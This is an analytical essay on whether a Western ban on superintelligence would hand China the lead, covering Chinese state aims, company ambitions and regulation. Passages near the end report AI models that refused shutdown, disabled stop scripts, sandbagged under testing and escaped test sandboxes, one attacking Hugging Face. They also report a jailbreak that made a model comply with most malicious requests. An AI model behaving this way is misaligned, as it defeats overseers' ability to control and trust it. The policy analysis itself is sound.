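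The assumption of steady speeds would no longer hold under recursive self-improvement. If Chinese companies automated enough research to double their old pace without American help, an eight-month lead would last only four months after a full stop. But if only American companies were close to automating their research, a halt would also keep them from gaining a much longer lead.

Some researchers and investors would probably also move to wherever frontier work remained legal. A ban would leave Nvidia with far fewer American buyers for its AI chips and a much stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell them to China. If Washington gave in, China could advance faster in AI than it did before the ban. Export controls would therefore matter more during a ban than they do now.

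### A ban with no end date

A permanent unilateral ban would outlast any finite lead. In the model, China catches up after 8 ÷ *s* months, which is finite unless *s* is zero, and China is clearly capable of some progress of its own. Doubling the lead to 16 months only doubles that time. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore can't rely on the American lead to protect the West. They need another reason to expect China not to build superintelligence, or a reason to think the West would be better off with the ban even if China did.

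China would still need time to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. Suppose this takes three more years at the current pace. China might reach today's frontier in eight months by copying existing models, then take three years at full speed or six at half speed. It would have superintelligence after three years and eight months or six years and eight months, compared with three years if the West had carried on. The ban would delay superintelligence by eight months to almost four years, but China would build it first.

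The effect also depends on the level of AI at which the restrictions begin. If a ban covered only superintelligence, American developers could keep their old pace, and probably their lead, until they approached that level. The lead would run out sooner under the Sanders–Casar bill, because its pause would also cover AI well below superintelligence.

A temporary ban could end before China caught up. It would have to be shorter than the lead, because American companies would also need time to rehire researchers and restart training. However, Congress could extend the ban past its original end date if safety research was going badly.

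### Restrictions already tried

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and a delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company announced another pause for its most capable models in September. Anthropic postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put general releases of new frontier models on hold. It also began waiting 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work.

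We can't learn much about the lead from these pauses because they were too short. Even if every American developer had lost six weeks and Chinese developers had lost none, an eight-month lead would have shrunk to six and a half months, and estimates of the lead differ by more than that. In fact, other companies carried on, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A pause at one company doesn't shorten the national lead if another American company has the best model.

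The lead seemed to grow that autumn, but Tom's Hardware attributes this to tighter rules on chip rental and better defences against distillation. Anthropic's postponed model would not have come out until later anyway, so any effect of the delay has yet to appear.

An American restriction on stem-cell research lasted long enough for economists to measure its effect. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for work on new lines. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citations to track research that built on important discoveries in the field, and estimated how much of it Americans would have produced without the policy.

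American output fell 35–40% short of that level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Researchers at elite American institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners drove the recovery.

So even a mild restriction can quickly weaken a country's position, but the damage need not last. American scientists recovered partly because the policy left them other funding and legal ways to continue. A ban on superintelligence would remove those options, and the Sanders–Casar bill would punish violations with prison, so a similar recovery would be unlikely while the ban lasted. Frontier AI would also be harder to move abroad than a stem-cell project, because it needs huge data centres and chips that the American government can stop rivals from getting. The stem-cell case is therefore better evidence that researchers look for ways around a restriction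 than of how much of its lead America would lose under a ban.

### A ban by Europe alone

A ban by Europe alone would hardly change the American lead over China. The lead might grow slightly if researchers at European companies such as France's Mistral moved to the United States. Europe would fall further behind both countries and have even less say over how they built the technology. Its hospitals and businesses could still buy foreign systems unless the law also banned their use.

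Europe could affect the American lead much more through ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, than by restricting its own AI developers. A European ban would do little to speed up Chinese developers as long as the Netherlands kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines. But if a dispute with Washington over the ban led the Dutch to relax those controls, China could gain far more from the machines than from the absence of European competitors.

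## Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Premise 2 of the objection is that Chinese developers would try to build superintelligence. People often confuse three aims here. A government may want to spread AI through the economy to make factories, hospitals and offices more productive. It may want AGI. Or it may want to race to superintelligence to dominate its rivals. China could pursue the first aim energetically for decades without attempting the third.

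Each aim should leave different evidence:

| Aim | Plans and budgets | Chips | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI | Adoption targets, help for users | Mostly running existing models | Little, since open models spread faster |
| Reaching AGI | Money for general-purpose research | A large share for experiments and training | Mostly commercial secrets |
| Racing to superintelligence | A crash programme with a deadline | Pooled in one or two projects | Closed models and guarded researchers |

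Some evidence fits all three, because chips from the same factory can be used for hospital software or for superintelligence. A government could also hide a small research programme, but a crash programme would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to conceal for long.

### State plans and money

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025. According to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, the council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, so China could meet them with models well behind the frontier or miss them even if it built superintelligence.

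Chinese state media also describe the initiative in terms of everyday use. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) gives examples such as smarter factories, smart pharmacies and devices that screen for signs of a stroke. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI and that over 600 million people use generative AI.

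The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues this policy. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (杨, 2026), an article in a Party journal, Yang Jianlei quotes the plan's main passage on AI. The planners want to use China's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many possible applications to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, and hope for a revolutionary leap in productivity.

The Party's Central Committee had set the plan's priorities in October 2025. It called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list did not include AI models. The committee's competitive language about AI, which urged China to seize the commanding heights, referred to industrial applications.

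The evidence that the state wants AGI is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translations often use "AGI" for this term, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. The Politburo met five months after ChatGPT's release, so it may well have meant chatbots.

The state's largest known investments are in chips. A national chip fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), nearly six times the 60 billion yuan in a national AI fund launched in January 2025. Neither fund is a budget for superintelligence. Chinese plans usually leave much of the funding to ministries, provinces and state banks, so people outside the government can't easily add up the total.

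Beijing refused Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years and wanted to get there first would probably have bought every good chip it could. The refusal makes sense if Beijing expects AI to matter over decades, although it could also be preparing for a longer race to superintelligence.

### What Xi has said

Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how humans should live with machines that have begun to think, and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), summarises his proposals. It describes AI as an engine of growth that should remain a trusted tool, and calls for systems to monitor risks, give early warnings and respond to emergencies. Xi also said that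 AI development should be a "symphony" of global cooperation and not a solo by one country.

This doesn't sound like a leader racing to superintelligence, but he was speaking to an international audience. *Kimi and Xi*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, interprets much of the speech as aimed at developing countries and raises the question of whether his support for open-source AI will last.

Xi Jinping's speeches to the Politburo are probably a better guide to policy, because they tell officials what to do. In 2018 he described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he called for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. He clearly wants China to be strong in AI, but neither speech set superintelligence as a goal.

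### How to weigh a Chinese source

Analysts of Chinese politics rank sources by how closely they reflect the leadership's position. Xi's speeches carry the most weight, along with documents from the Central Committee and the State Council. Editorials and "commentator" articles in outlets such as *People's Daily* and Xinhua come next, because they represent the institution's view rather than one writer's. Articles by individual scholars count for less, even in the same outlets. Commercial media are weak evidence of policy, though they often reflect industry opinion well.

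An article's weight depends on both its author and the type of publication. *Qiushi* is the Central Committee's theoretical journal, so it outranks most periodicals, but an article there by Xi carries far more weight than one by a professor. The journal's website also republishes material from elsewhere, including the Xinhua commentary and Yang's article, which first appeared in a less important journal. A careless reader could cite either as the view of *Qiushi*.

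Introvigne (2026), in *“Magnifica Humanitas” and Xi Jinping’s Thought on AI*, argues that a long theoretical essay in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, is "always a signal" of an ideological line. His example is a May essay by Renmin University's Party secretary on using AI to build a Chinese system of knowledge guided by Marxism. Even if he is right, such an essay shows what officials should believe about AI and knowledge, but gives little indication of how many chips the state will devote to building superintelligence.

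An isolated article is also weaker evidence than a phrase that officials begin to repeat. When Beijing changes policy, the new wording usually spreads to central documents and then to ministries and provinces, where it affects budgets and rules.

### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of such an explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which is the basis of recursive self-improvement.

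According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's term, *zhineng baofa*, is slightly ambiguous. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but a threat to human survival is serious under either translation.

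The *Qiushi* article stands out from what other official publications printed that year. In June, Yang insisted that AI was a tool of production with no independent consciousness, and treated the fear that machines would replace humans as a misunderstanding. Less than two weeks before the article, a *People's Daily* commentary, *“乌镇时间”，为人工智能立心* (张, 2026), reassured readers that the "singularity" had not arrived and that humans still had the initiative.

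More worried views had already appeared in lower-ranking publications. In August a journal in Jiangsu province published *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (唐, 2026), in which Tang Shiqi, a dean at Peking University, asked whether humans could avoid giving up their place as rulers of the world to something cleverer. He left open whether AI would always lag behind people in intuition and feeling. This kind of worry then appeared in *Qiushi*, a more authoritative publication.

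The article does not necessarily reflect a change of policy. It doesn't call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view. A change of policy should show up in central documents, for example as limits on automated AI research. The article is good evidence that the Party now permits open discussion of human extinction from AI, but much weaker evidence of what the Party will do about that risk.

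The warning's implications for premise 2 are also unclear. Officials who don't believe in an intelligence explosion have little reason to race towards one or to prevent it. Once they believe in it, they might try to stop it, or they might decide that China has to be the country that controls it. Many American officials who came to believe in AGI decided that their own country had to win.

### What the companies want

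The companies are much more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a conference in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10–20 years. According to Vedomosti, he added that the AI revolution's success could be measured by whether it replaces the vast majority of jobs. A system able to replace that many jobs would be at least close to AGI.

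Alibaba went further on 24 September 2025, when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence. In the first stage AI learns from humans, in the second it acts on their behalf, and in the third it improves itself and surpasses them. Wu called AGI a certainty and only the beginning. The roadmap can't have been a response to the Statement on Superintelligence, which came out on 22 October. Opponents of a ban later cited the roadmap against the Statement.

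Accounts of the roadmap often mention $53 billion, but Alibaba announced that investment (380 billion yuan over three years) in February 2025, seven months before the roadmap. The money is for cloud computing and AI infrastructure, which also serve ordinary business customers, so it isn't a budget for superintelligence. Wu said in September that Alibaba would spend more. He was speaking at the company's cloud conference, where a grand vision of AI's future also helps sell computing power.

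Zhipu and Tencent now talk openly about recursive self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight.

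The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a paper in which 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of AI self-improvement. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, also describes five levels in *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), and puts most current work at levels two and three, where AI looks for ways to improve and chooses what experience to learn from. At level five, AI could change the improvement process itself. That is still some way off, because models tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones and good research judgement is hard to automate.

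jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. But a company could reach superintelligence without choosing it as a goal if it built an AI that could do its researchers' jobs and put it to work on the next model. How far it got would depend on its chips, how hard the remaining research was, and whether somebody stopped it.

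Premise 2 also requires only one serious attempt. Suppose that ten Chinese companies each had a 20% chance of trying to build superintelligence, and that their decisions were independent. The chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In reality the decisions would be linked, because the companies watch each other and answer to the same government. A government order could reduce the chance to almost nothing, but without one, some company would quite likely try.

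### Whether their spending matches their ambitions

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba's $53 billion comes to about $18 billion a year. Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also announced superintelligence as a goal, made about $72 billion of capital investments in 2025, four times as much. The comparison is rough because both totals include infrastructure for other products. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are much smaller than Alibaba, and Anthropic argues that Chinese developers lack the compute, revenue and capital to compete at the frontier.

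ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a January discussion between leading Chinese researchers. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had far more compute and could devote much of it to next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. A company racing to superintelligence would try to spend most of its compute on research instead, but it would then need another source of income.

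Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at Tencent, thought the shortage of people willing to take big risks was a bigger problem than chips. He said Chinese teams are confident they can reproduce a method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but few want to explore long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows what will succeed. Superintelligence is an even more uncertain project. An attempt is still possible, but most Chinese companies have not been working as if they expect to get there first.

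### The case that the race is an American story

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China isn't obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge and considers the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

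Some of those actors probably believe it, but they may also benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. An American AI company can cite a Chinese threat to argue against regulation, for government support or, in Anthropic's case, for controls on its Chinese competitors.

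Wu's roadmap shows that at least one Chinese company does talk about superintelligence. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim was about racing to build it for geopolitical dominance, which Wu didn't propose.

Chinese public debate gives this reading some support. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. Duff found no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. However, he thinks writers probably censored themselves because the subject is sensitive, so their silence doesn't show that officials are uninterested. The study was also published in May, six months before the *Qiushi* article.

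In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the assumptions behind Anthropic's view of the competition. He complains that ever since he entered the field in 2017, people have told him AGI was two years away. He also argues that China is worse than the United States at spreading new technology, citing Chinese businesses' adoption of cloud computing at half the American rate. If so, AI Plus could be an attempt to fix a long-standing weakness rather than part of a race to superintelligence.

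Ding's argument is mostly about how fast AI will change the balance of power, so it doesn't show what Beijing wants. He also says little about recursive self-improvement, which could produce much more capable systems before most businesses have adopted today's. He makes a stronger case that good models alone won't give China an advantage than that nobody there will try to build superintelligence.

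### The case that China is competing for the lead

Anthropic believes that the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power". It cites tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips, and notes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies trying to build frontier AI. Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their armed forces catch up with America's and eventually surpass them. China's military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

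The official record supports part of this. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. But military use of existing models is a form of AI adoption, and a country can want to lead an industry without wanting superintelligence. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over the best models, their adoption at home and abroad, and political stability, which is closer to its critics' view than their dispute suggests.

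In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for the United States to race to AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told reporters that China was racing towards AGI too. The recommendation shows how seriously the commission took the threat, but it isn't evidence that China has a similar programme.

Others think China would race as soon as it understood what was at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that once the Party "wakes up to AGI" it has a clear path to being competitive. If he is right, China's present restraint is a poor guide to its future behaviour. China may seem restrained only because it can't yet race.

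One way to tell them apart is to see what China does when it can get more of the chips it lacks. The government turned down the H200, which is evidence against an urgent state race to build superintelligence. But Chinese companies rent, buy and smuggle American chips wherever they can. They evidently want to build better models than the domestic chip supply allows, although they would need many of the same chips just to serve their customers.

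China's openness about AI is becoming less reliable as evidence of restraint. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models proprietary, and there were reports in 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers against travelling to the United States. Ordinary commercial and security concerns could explain both. There is good public evidence that the state wants to spread AI and lead the industry, and that several companies want to build AGI or something more advanced, but no such evidence that the state has begun a crash programme to build superintelligence.

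### How a Western ban might change China's aims

China chose its present aims while American companies were ahead and still advancing, and a ban would remove that competition. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could push China into one even if it isn't racing now. An American halt that Beijing could verify might make a race less likely, because Chinese officials would have less reason to fear an American superintelligence and Chinese companies would have no new American successes to imitate.

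A ban might also make the danger more believable. Huxiu says the safety warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic are a business strategy, because fear helps them raise money and only the largest companies can afford expensive safety reviews. A law that stopped those companies from building their most ambitious product would be harder to dismiss. But suspicious officials might still think the American government was continuing the work in secret.

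A ban would also give China a chance to overtake the West. Yang considers China's habit of following others a deeper problem than its dependence on foreign chips, and says that moving from following to leading is a key problem China must now solve. If a ban stopped American developers, a Chinese company could take the lead just by continuing its work. Investors and officials who had thought the lead was out of reach might then put in much more money.

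The balance between these effects depends partly on how long the ban lasts, because China's chip shortage could ease in the 2030s and leaders with different views might be in power by then.

Whether China tries to build superintelligence also depends on what its leaders believe about it. If they regard it as an especially profitable technology, an American ban would help them by removing a rival. If they believe *Qiushi*'s warning, the absence of a rival makes the project less urgent but no safer. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A Party with that priority has a strong reason to want superintelligence if it could control it, and a strong reason not to build it if it might be unable to.

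Chinese companies kept talking about recursive self-improvement in November 2026, after the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but those pauses were too short to show how the companies would respond to a Western ban. A ban would probably change the companies' aims less than the state's. Zhipu and Alibaba would still want to build the most capable models they could, they would face fewer competitors, and only the Chinese government could order them to stop.

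## How China and other authoritarian states govern their own AI research

Some Chinese company would quite likely try to build superintelligence if nobody stopped it, so premise 3 depends on whether Chinese rules would stop it. To do that, a rule would have to cover research inside companies, because a company can build and use a powerful system without ever selling it. The rule would also have to address loss of control, not only what chatbots tell the public, and officials would have to enforce it.

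China has several national rules on AI, but none of the clearly binding ones both reaches research and deals directly with loss of control:

| Rule | Date | Binding? | Covers research before release? | Deals with loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Ethics review measures | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes | Mainly promises support for it | No |
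| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

### Rules for public services

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the Chinese internet, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

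This exemption covers the work that a ban on superintelligence would most need to stop. The Measures would not apply to a company that used its model only to design the next one, and recursive self-improvement could advance far before the company wanted to launch a product.

Public services have much stricter duties, mostly about content. They must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. The government softened the rules before adopting them. The Library of Congress (2023) found that the final version dropped two clauses, one making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data's sources and the other requiring them to ask users for their real identities.

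Before launching a chatbot, a company tests the model against a technical standard. The February 2024 version lists 31 risks, including content that violates socialist values, discrimination, unfair business practices and infringement of people's rights. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

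The company then sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Provincial officials test the model and pass the application to the national CAC, which can ask for changes or issue a filing number. The company must also file a description of its algorithm. The law calls this "filing", but in practice it works like a licence, because officials can shut down a chatbot that has no number.

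The 2024 standard also advises developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. But it sets no test for these abilities, so a model can pass without anyone checking for them.

The rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover products that imitate a person's character and interact with users emotionally. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. These rules address real harms, but they don't apply to a model that writes software in a laboratory.

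### Laws that reach the laboratory

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI. The legislature responded by adding Article 20, which mostly commits the state to supporting AI. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), the state will support basic AI research and algorithm development, and promote the infrastructure they need. The article also provides for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives developers no specific duties.

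The amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for serious breaches of cybersecurity duties to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies and 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed* (2025). Alibaba's planned investment in cloud computing and AI averages about 10 million yuan every 40 minutes. The fine alone wouldn't deter a company of that size, so the power to suspend its business matters much more.

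China's ethics review rules reach further into research than its other binding rules. Since December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive research, including on AI, have had to set up ethics committees and submit projects to them before starting. Outside experts must also check the committee's decision on some kinds of project, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger people's safety or health.

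China's ethics rules give it a procedure it could use to stop dangerous AI research, but they don't require anyone to stop it. In principle, an ethics committee could reject a project to build a self-improving AI. But the company appoints the committee, and the rules set no limit on a model's capabilities. The list of projects that need outside review is based on a system's purpose, so it might not cover a general-purpose model.

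### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials discuss loss of control most openly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding. TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body, publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered loss of control. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, published a year later, this scenario came after a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September 2026.

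Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing explained the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival. The same version warned that terrorists could use AI to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, went further. Its preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. A box in the document describes models that refused to shut down, disabled the scripts meant to stop them, or deliberately did worse on a task once they detected that they were being tested. Some had also broken out of their test environments into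 real systems.

Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about the same kind of escape, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's longer version of the Reuters report. Chinese regulators evidently follow the same incidents that worry American researchers.

But TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It wants regulators to tolerate mistakes in new technology and to use sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and looser rules. It proposes studying common international norms for catastrophic risks, which suggests it doesn't think China has settled on norms of its own. The framework includes safety guidelines for research and development, which the 2023 Measures don't cover.

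Loss of control is also only one of many dangers on TC260's list. TC260 includes American export controls, and classifies the loss of foreign chips and software as an inherent safety risk of AI, in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, argues that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while Beijing worries about it escaping the order of the state and society. An official could honestly cite TC260's framework to support either a pause in dangerous research or a faster programme to replace American chips.

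The framework is voluntary, but it can influence companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI businesses. TC260's ideas can also become national standards, some of which are mandatory.

This may be happening with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. It tells developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and says users should have the final decision. China has since begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

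A general AI law is much further off. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said only that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

### Filings, penalties and campaigns

The CAC had approved 302 generative AI services under the filing system by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. The system has also delayed important companies. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, but could not open it to the whole public until the end of August. The government was willing to make one of its leading AI companies wait for months while American companies moved ahead. Baidu could continue its research in the meantime, so the delay affected its product more than its technology.

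Most known penalties concern content, fraud or missing paperwork. In 2024 officials in a district of Chongqing made a small company switch off its AI writing tool for 15 days because of text the tool had produced. In the first three months of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. Typical targets were apps that undressed people in photographs, cloned voices without consent or operated without a filing number.

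Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly penalised any developer because a model could deceive its testers, improve itself or help build a weapon. That isn't surprising, since no clearly binding rule limits those abilities. Officials may also have intervened in private, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports describe enforcement as campaign-style, selective and uneven. Officials concentrate on one problem for a few months, punish many offenders, and move on when the leadership's priorities change. This works reasonably well against fake celebrity videos, because missing some of them does limited damage. It would be a poor way to prevent superintelligence, because a single uninspected project could be enough to build it.

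Local governments are another weak point. Officials earn promotion partly through economic growth, so they have a reason to protect a successful AI company in their city. During a national campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Compliance improved only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

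The regulators also lack some of the necessary tests. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safety guardrails urgently needed to improve (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). Finding out whether a model is concealing its abilities is much harder than testing for these problems, and no country can do it reliably yet.

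### What Chinese laboratories test and publish

Before a major release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually publish long reports on whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, act deceptively, or speed up AI research. Chinese developers publish much less about dangerous capabilities, although they often disclose more about how they built their models. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index for winter 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also received a D, so nationality explains only part of the difference. Scores depend partly on disclosure, so a company that tested carefully but published little would score badly.

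Independent tests suggest that the problem goes beyond a lack of publicity. When CAISI tried a common trick for getting around safety training on several models in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to Reuters. But American models were involved in a worse escape in July, when OpenAI's agents got out of their tests and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

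Regulation is also difficult because most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models. TC260 acknowledges that users can weaken or remove such a model's safety mechanisms and that the developer can't repair every copy. The filing system doesn't help much, because a regulator can shut down a company's chatbot but not the copies of its model on other people's computers.

Some Chinese institutions do work on severe risks. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and be open about safety. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as hacking, deception and self-replication, and found none had crossed a red line.

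Research on AI self-improvement also continues in the open. On 10 September 2026, four days before TC260's warning, Chinese researchers posted the paper that set out five levels of self-improvement. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* describes a related system that slightly improved a language model over four cycles by choosing and revising its own training experiments. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead to full recursive self-improvement. Still, the fact that scientists can publish plans for this research suggests that the government isn't trying to stop it.

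### Whether the Party could stop research

The present rules are weak, but the Party would still have power over companies if it decided to act. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market launch of the financial technology company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. Both decisions came after Jack Ma, who founded the two companies, had publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and no court or legislature blocked either decision.

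Frontier AI would also be relatively easy to find, because only a few companies can afford the chips and electricity for a large training run. The Party has committees inside most of these companies. Chinese technology companies obey informal orders, as they did when Beijing discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H200.

#### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running warehouses full of specialised computers that use huge amounts of electricity, much like AI data centres. China had about 44% of the world's Bitcoin computing power in May 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

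On 21 May a committee of the State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan closed mines within weeks, and Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 of them by 20 June. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by about half. In September the government made the ban national and permanent.

After China's ban, many miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries, and the network had fully recovered by the end of the year. As a result of the ban, China's main rival, the United States, became the largest mining country.

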